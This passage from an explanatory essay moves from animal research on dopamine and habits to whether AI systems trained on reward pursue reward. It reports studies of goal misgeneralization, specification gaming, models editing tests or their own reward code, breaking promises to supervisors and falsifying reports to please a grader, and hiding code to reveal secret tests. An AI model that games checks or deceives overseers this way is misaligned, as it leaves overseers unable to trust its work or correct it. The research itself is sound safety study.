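A more direct test is to trigger the signal artificially, as the imaginary lever does in a rat's brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues did this in mice choosing freely between two ports (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice came to favour the port where the researchers triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a region that responds strongly to reward. They may have been seeking the signal, or the signal may just have strengthened whatever they had done before it. To tell which,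 a researcher could let the mice learn away from the ports that the stimulation had become unpleasant, then see whether they changed their choice as soon as they returned to the ports.

### Challenges to the standard account

Other experiments question whether dopamine signals errors about reward in particular. The brain scans in Daw's experiment already gave a mixed result. Activity in the ventral striatum should have followed model-free predictions alone, but it also reflected model-based ones, and more so in people who planned more. (A scan measures blood flow, so part of this may not have come from dopamine.)

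In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was paired with food. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues as well as their later errors in predicting reward. This signal may be part of how animals like Tolman and Honzik's rats learn without reward.

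In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed that an animal learns by looking back from a reward to find out what came before it more often than chance would explain, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In the standard theory, the animal looks forward from a cue to the reward it predicts. In one test, the researchers gave mice drops of sugary liquid at random times. The standard theory predicts that the dopamine response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect drops in that place, but the response grew.

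In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also doubt that animals learn simply because a cue and a reward occur close together. They found that behaviour depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come. If food arrives every two minutes on average, a tone signalling food within ten seconds cuts the expected wait by a factor of about 12. If food arrived every 15 seconds on average, the same tone would reveal very little.

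All these theories give reward a special place in what animals learn about, but the challenges weaken the idea that dopamine is the single number that an animal's brain works to maximise. If Jeong and colleagues are right, much of the dopamine signal carries information about causes, which an animal can use for any goal it has.

### Habits that don't depend on value

Both of the strategies in Daw's task assign values to actions. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't involve values at all. In their model, each action $a$ in a situation $s$ has a habit strength $H(s,a)$, which changes after every choice:

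$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[c(a) - H(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 if the agent chose $a$ and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a habit that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after 10 repetitions and 0.99 after 50. The equation has no term for food, so spoiling the food can't weaken the habit. A separate goal-directed system first picks good actions, and they become habits because the agent repeats them.

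The model without values explains Adams's overtrained rats, but so does model-free learning, in which a rat keeps its old value for pressing until it experiences the bad result. The theories differ about what strengthens a habit. If two rats press equally often but one gets a larger pellet for each press, model-free learning gives pressing a higher value for that rat, while in the model without values the two habits are equally strong.

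Greenstreet and colleagues found a signal in mice that could do what this model requires. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, accompanied movements towards one side and hardly responded to the water. This release was large early in training and shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

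They call this an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. For example, if a mouse goes left after low tones 90% of the time, going left produces an error of 0.1, compared with 0.5 if it goes left half the time. A larger or smaller drink than usual did not significantly change the signal, but it did change dopamine release in the ventral striatum.

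When the researchers artificially triggered the signal as a mouse moved to one side, the mouse became more likely to choose that side after similar sounds later in the session. Triggering it when the mouse reached the water port had no such effect, and mice didn't seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation. So the signal could teach mice to repeat a choice even though they didn't want the signal itself.

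Repetition alone can't solve the task, however. In a computer model, a learner that used only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it could only repeat its own random choices. A learner that used only reward prediction errors did learn, and one that used both learned faster. In line with the model, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on mice early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

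Describing a mouse as seeking reward thus explains how such a habit began. But if the water loses its appeal, "it goes left after low tones" may predict an expert mouse's behavior better than "it is trying to get water." Greenstreet and colleagues didn't devalue the water in these experiments, so they have only indirect evidence that the association is a habit in Dickinson's sense.

### When the goal decides what is rewarding

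Food rewards a hungry rat no matter what the experimenter intends. People can also find something rewarding just because it meets a goal they have adopted. Crossing a chalk line on the pavement means nothing to most pedestrians, but it can delight a runner who has decided it marks the finish.

Molinaro and Collins argued in 2023 that theories of learning should start from goals. Psychologists have usually studied primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, such as money, which get their value from a connection with primary ones. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* adds a third class, outcomes that are valuable only because of what a person is currently trying to do. It cites evidence that people can learn from new outcomes of this kind, using some of the same brain circuits as for other rewards.

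People's attention also affects what they find rewarding. A player may learn about one pair of options that pay 1 and 2 points, and another pair that pay 8 and 10. Later, she may overrate the 2, which was the better choice in its pair, and underrate the 8, which was the worse one. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that this happens because players learn from an internal reward as well as from the points. It discusses an experiment by Hayes and Wedell, who occasionally asked some players how many points they expected from an option and others how they felt about it. Although the payments were the same, the players asked about points showed less of this bias.

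A defender of reward can answer that an internal reward is still a reward. We can write a function that gives the runner 1 for crossing the chalk line, and standard learning theory will describe how she gets faster. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* grants that such a function might exist for any goal, but objects that it may not satisfactorily explain why people pursue the activities they do. This seems right in the runner's case. We can write the function only once we know she has chosen the line as her finish, and we have to write a new one if she moves the finish to the next lamp post. The reward helps to explain how she improved, but we need her goal to explain why crossing the line was rewarding.

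The order is different for a thirsty mouse that learns to go to the left port for water. Water was rewarding before the mouse had any interest in the port, and the reward created that interest. Someone who eats stale popcorn in a cinema may once have gone through both stages, first liking popcorn and then buying it on purpose, but neither the taste nor a purpose is now the best predictor of whether they will reach for more.

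## Whether systems trained on reward pursue reward

Scientists still disagree about which signal in an animal's brain, if any, is its reward. We know what the reward is for an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, because engineers write the program that calculates it. Many researchers have inferred that a sufficiently capable system would try to get as much of this reward as possible, perhaps by taking control of the computer that issues it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this doesn't follow.

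### Where reward enters

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets a neural network act and then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, $R$ is the reward that followed its action, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the reward only sets how far they move.

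Suppose a robot rat has a single weight, $\theta$, and turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with even odds, and happens to turn left. The last factor is then 0.5, so with $\alpha = 1$ a reward of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the chance of a left turn to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the chance to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%. The training program needs the reward to compute the update, but the network never has to receive it. The robot now turns left more often, but that doesn't mean it turns left in order to be rewarded.

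Turner concludes that agents trained on reward won't come to value reward above all else. He also concludes that reward isn't a kind of utility function, because it serves to strengthen certain behaviour, not to measure how good an outcome is. For example, a trainer can give bonuses for progress without thinking that the steps have any value in themselves.

On this view, what an agent comes to pursue depends on what was happening inside it when the reward arrived. Turner imagines someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person to eat the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Neither thought is about reward. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, and they would have come a little closer to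 caring about reward itself.

Turner makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. By the time the robot works out what the button does, training has strengthened its ways of finding and clearing rubbish. It can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it should leave the button alone. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward.

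Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, whether they pursue reward itself or something that goes along with it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that head for red objects just as much as robots that seek reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but people mostly care about other things.

### Replies to Turner

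Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume much more exploration than a real agent can safely do. An agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, but an agent that never tries a drug, for example, can't learn how rewarding it is.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a stronger objection in a comment on Turner's essay. Training searches for policies that earn more reward, and an agent that understands its situation can predict which action will be rewarded. Christiano expects this to outperform simply trying to do the task. Lukas Finnveden added that even small differences between the reward and the task would matter. Suppose human raters grade a chatbot's answers and slightly favour confident ones. A chatbot that predicts what the raters will like and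 answers accordingly would earn slightly more reward, on average, than one that aims only to be correct.

Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage might not be enough to make training produce a reward-seeking policy, because other features of the training algorithm could favour the policy that aims at the task. An agent that already cares about the task might also avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. So reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but Christiano's argument still gives a good reason to expect some of it wherever graders make predictable mistakes.

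Turner's argument applies less well to agents that plan. AIXI, for example, maximises expected reward by construction. Game-playing programs in the style of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, search possible continuations for the one most likely to win. When they are ahead, they will give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world.

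Turner has argued that even AlphaZero doesn't strictly aim at reward, because its search relies on a trained network's estimates, which might favour something that tends to accompany winning. But a longer search corrects these estimates by reaching more finished games, where the rules determine who won. Such a search seems to aim at reward, but that reward is a win under the rules of the game. The program doesn't model the computer it runs on, so its search doesn't include ways to rewrite its own score.

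### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with a simple video game illustrates how training on a reward can produce an agent that pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

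When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way and compared it with a program that moved right at random. The program hit the coin by accident in 55.5% of levels, and the agent picked it up only 3.6 percentage points more often.

The agent could also have been trying to reach the right-hand wall, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that it could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Their system also had a critic, which estimates future reward to help train the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had always been. Training on the same reward had therefore left the two parts with different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the part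 that acts and being near the wall for the critic.

In another of their experiments, a simulated mouse learned mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to that corner. A third agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When there were plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. Keys had been such a reliable step towards reward that the agent seemed to pursue them for their own sake.

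More varied training largely removes the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then found it wherever it was placed.

These results show that we can't infer an agent's goal from its training reward, but they provide little evidence about whether a more knowledgeable agent would pursue reward itself. The CoinRun agent saw only the pixels of a game, so it had no opportunity to learn that it was in training or that a program was awarding it points.

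### Gaming the specification

The CoinRun agent scored badly on its own reward once the coin moved. In the opposite failure, called specification gaming, a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an AI that earned points at checkpoints in a boat-racing game and learned that it could score more by circling the checkpoints forever than by finishing the race.

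People often call this "reward hacking", but the term has several meanings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to a poor result on the true reward. The paper shows that stand-ins are rarely safe from this. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes training that reinforces unwanted behaviour from a model cheating on a task it has been given. A model could cheat in this way without ever having earned reward for it.

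In December 2025 Turner reconsidered his essay because many readers thought that reward hacking by language models had refuted it. He disagreed, arguing that nearly all of the reported cases were specification gaming. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write a program that sorts lists, and checks it with five tests. A model that games the specification might write a program that only stores the five correct answers. A reward optimiser in Turner's sense would try to raise the score itself, for example by overwriting the file that records it. A third model might write a good program only because it expects the grader to reward it, and nobody could identify that motive by reading the program.

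Turner supported his view with an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model edit its own reward code. He reported 8 cases of tampering in about 33,000 trials, but the correct figure is 45 in 32,768, or roughly one in 700.

He did withdraw his argument that an agent could only come to care mainly about reward if thoughts about reward were present early in training, before it developed other goals. The argument seems to fit people, who value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models have read a great deal about rewards, graders and AI training before their reward training starts. They can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start of that training, which can strengthen those thoughts if they precede success.

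Turner therefore now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and try to influence the reward signal. He also points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might only mean that it wants to do well. Researchers needed a test that didn't rely on models' stated reasons.

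### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they change those beliefs and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

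To teach a model what the grader likes, Højmark and colleagues train it further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that present the claim as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour. Telling the model directly doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe it, or may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

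One new belief would still be hard to interpret. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs with the feature $f$, here comprehensions, then

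$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader rewards the feature and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers its opposite. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The design resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which every rat had two foods and only the spoiled one differed.

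A percentage that starts near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction, so for most comparisons the researchers convert $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts about as much as going from 90% to 96%.

They applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Besides comprehensions, they tested two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and set these three against each other. These tests required 36 newly trained models for each checkpoint.

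The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones against all three opponents. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some of the more realistic tasks.

Later checkpoints might simply have learned the documents better. The flat results for the other parties don't rule this out, because a model indifferent between users and OpenAI's leadership would show no gap however well it had learned about them. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others separately and found that none adequately explained the rise.

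### Promises and graders

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its work without the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
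|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much more. This suggests that the late checkpoint already behaved as if finishing was what counted. Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which may have made all the copies more honest. The early checkpoint did break fewer promises under either belief than it had before. But a general rise in honesty can't easily explain why the late checkpoint's behaviour depended so much more on which party wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

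To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, since training did shift the model towards users, but the result also shows that the direction of a small gap isn't a reliable guide to which party a model was trained to please.

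Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a better check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model picked up cheating less strongly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that.

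### Reward as an end or a means

The late o3 checkpoint comes closer to Turner's reward optimiser than the CoinRun agent does. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, although the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes another example, in which the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

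Turner's prediction still stands, however. He asked for a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself, and a model that keeps its promise to satisfy a grader leaves the signal alone. The researchers selected the odd-number transcript, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A large gap shows that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, but not that they matter more than everything else, since the test compares the grader with only a few other parties. The rising trend comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks.

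Evidence from other models is similar. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when grading did not come up in the prompt or the model's output. In Claude Fable 5, such awareness grew during training, and suppressing it lowered the model's reward and changed its behaviour, mostly in style and presentation. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but in Fable 5 the awareness did affect behaviour.

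Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test questions or playing down problems, though they don't yet do so very coherently. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood, warns against assuming that reward is their goal. Several related motives would produce much the same behaviour. For example, a model might want its work to look good to whoever reads it, whether or not that reader's opinion is ever turned into a reward.

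Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish valuing reward for itself from pursuing it as a means. A model might pursue the grader's approval as an end, or to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. In either case, it does what the grader rewards as long as the grader is watching. Once approval no longer has any consequences, only a model that values it for itself would keep pursuing it.

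The same method might help here. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its training has ended for good and another that more is coming, and compare their grader gaps. If the gap disappeared in the first copy, approval was probably a means to something else. If it remained, the model might value approval for its own sake, or it might be following the grader out of habit, like Adams's overtrained rats.

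## Whether stable goals predict what language models do

Knowing a language model's goal helps us predict what it will do only if it still has that goal the next time we run it. We can't assume this, because a model's output is usually partly random, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers have looked for stable goals in models' mistakes, effort, internal signals and choices.

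### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested instead that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He gave the example of people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but often undermine themselves and change their aims.

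Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{Bias}_i^2 + \text{Variance}_i\right)}$$

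where $i$ runs over the questions.

Suppose two models each write the same program many times, and an engineer checks every version with ten tests. The first model's programs always pass the same six tests and fail the other four. The second model's programs pass each test 60% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect result is 0.4 for both models. The first model's results never vary, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second model averages 0.6 on every test, so its squared bias is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, its variance is 0.24, and its error-incoherence is $0.24/0.4 = 0.6$.

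Hägele and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the smaller open models of the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the rise, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for all the models except Sonnet 4.

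Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

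In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Another five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the last six ranked it by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function would explain each one's behaviour. In every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

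These rankings are weak evidence about behaviour because they record the opinions of a few people, whom *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes as the author's friends. They may also reflect how many goals an entity has more than how well its actions fit together. A worm's life is easier to sum up in one goal than the life of a woman with a job, a garden and three children, even if she manages all of them sensibly.

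### What inconsistent mistakes imply

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent even though it rarely goes wrong. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety.

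Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure itself. In the version behind the main results on model size, nearly all of the error on a question counts as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right. Graham and colleagues made up some sets of nine answers and scored them with the original code:

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
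|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.00 |
| Four right, three for one wrong answer, two for another | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the three options | 0.94 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong answer | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random. The pass-or-fail version in the programming example has a similar problem. A model that passes a test eight times out of nine gets an incoherence score of 0.89 on that test, while one that fails it eight times out of nine gets 0.11.

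Across a set of questions, the incoherence score is roughly the number of times a model departs from its usual answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answers to four questions out of ten, and gets each of the other six wrong 30% of the time. On average it departs from its usual answers 1.8 times and is wrong 5.8 times, for a score of 0.31. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of the other nine wrong 10% of the time. It is more consistent, departing from its usual answers only 0.9 times on average, but its incoherence score is higher, at 0.47, because it is wrong only 1.9 times.

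Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the trend with model size. They reanalysed the original data on the hardest questions for three families of open models, using four other measures. One, for example, was how often two answers to the same question disagree. By all four measures, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest.

This criticism doesn't explain the result about longer reasoning as easily, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes instead that a longer argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the result may reflect the questions more than the models.

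Even a perfect measure of how inconsistent a model's mistakes are wouldn't show whether it has a goal. A rat that finds the cheese nine times in ten, and makes a different wrong turn each time it fails, is clearly trying to reach the cheese even though its errors are mostly variance. If another rat keeps running its old route after the experimenter has moved the cheese, its errors are all bias, but it may be running from habit with no goal at all. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that variation can serve a goal, since in some games the best strategy is to choose moves at random. In rock paper scissors, for example, a player who always picks rock is easy to beat.

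Inconsistent mistakes are better evidence against the idea that a model pursues the same wrong goal every time. Another co-author defended the paper on roughly these grounds, arguing that if a model strays from what it was trained to do, it is safer if it strays in a different direction on each run. That seems right, but most of the tasks had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate if the training objective were mistaken. Training can also produce very consistent mistakes, as it did with the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin.

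### Effort compared with ability

A model may know what it is supposed to achieve and still not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

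All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by up to a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by having it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task. They then simulated 10,000 towers. For each tower, they added errors as large as the model's to the blocks' true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

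A tower made from two of four blocks averages 15 cm if the blocks are chosen at random and is 17 cm if they are the two tallest. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 0.67$. A model that measures badly enough that it could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

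In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some cases, random events interfered with their actions and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it was building something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

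Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. This suggests that the shortfall wasn't caused by the length of the transcript, which can make a model perform worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when told that its answer didn't matter and better when told to "really go for it", but still not as well as its abilities allowed.

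The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently the models rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that a model that cuts corners on one task is likely to do so on another. But all the tasks involved blocks, so it is unclear how far this extends.

A low score may also mean that the model had another goal. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short may avoid taking twenty measurements. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

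### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and also examined what happens inside it. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. This was the model that performed just as well on rotated grids but sometimes picked up a key after the researchers had removed the door.

On other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys signal progress, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

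The goal also predicted the model's moves less well on larger grids. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. The model may have pursued the goal less consistently on large grids, or it may have lost track of where things were.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate networks that read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The best probe correctly identified about 70 to 75% of the grid squares. It nearly always labelled the goal square correctly, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was less reliable at identifying walls. The model seems to have represented the grid imprecisely, with the goal in about the right place.

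On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map the probe recovered. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map. But there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is correct, so some of these matches would arise by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did (87% versus 82.5%).

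Another probe was used to test for planning. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the activations just before the model began to reason, and 66.5% from those just after. It was less accurate on longer sequences, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases from the earlier activations, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This is some evidence of planning, but random guessing is a weak comparison. A model often walks several squares in a straight line, so guessing five moves to the right would also do better than 0.1%.

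A model can contain a map without using it to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This had no effect when they changed a single layer at the positions where they had found the map. It worked only when they changed every layer at once, either at the positions where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. They therefore found information about the goal, but not the particular mechanism that turns it into moves.

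When GPT-OSS-20B could not see part of the grid until it came near, it retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The larger GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, did the same. Its reasoning was mostly about its current position, with little about its earlier moves. Someone who knew only the models' goal would not have predicted this behavior.

### Choices between outcomes

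The researchers supplied the goals in these tests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have preferences of their own. According to Graham and colleagues, Mazeika's team gave each model thousands of choices between two outcomes and fitted a utility function to its answers.

The functions were of a type named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$, and its utility varies around that average with variance $\sigma^2$ from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is then

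$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should choose the first over the third 98% of the time. A model that preferred the third outcome to the first would be choosing in a circle, and no function of this type would fit it well.

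Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit language models' choices steadily better as the models increased in scale. This is a real finding about the models because these functions assign utilities to outcomes and so can't fit every possible set of choices, unlike utility functions that depend on an agent's whole history.

Forcing a model to choose can make it seem to have a preference when it has none. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. A model with no preference would still have to name a country, and a slight association with the country's name might sway its choice. Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

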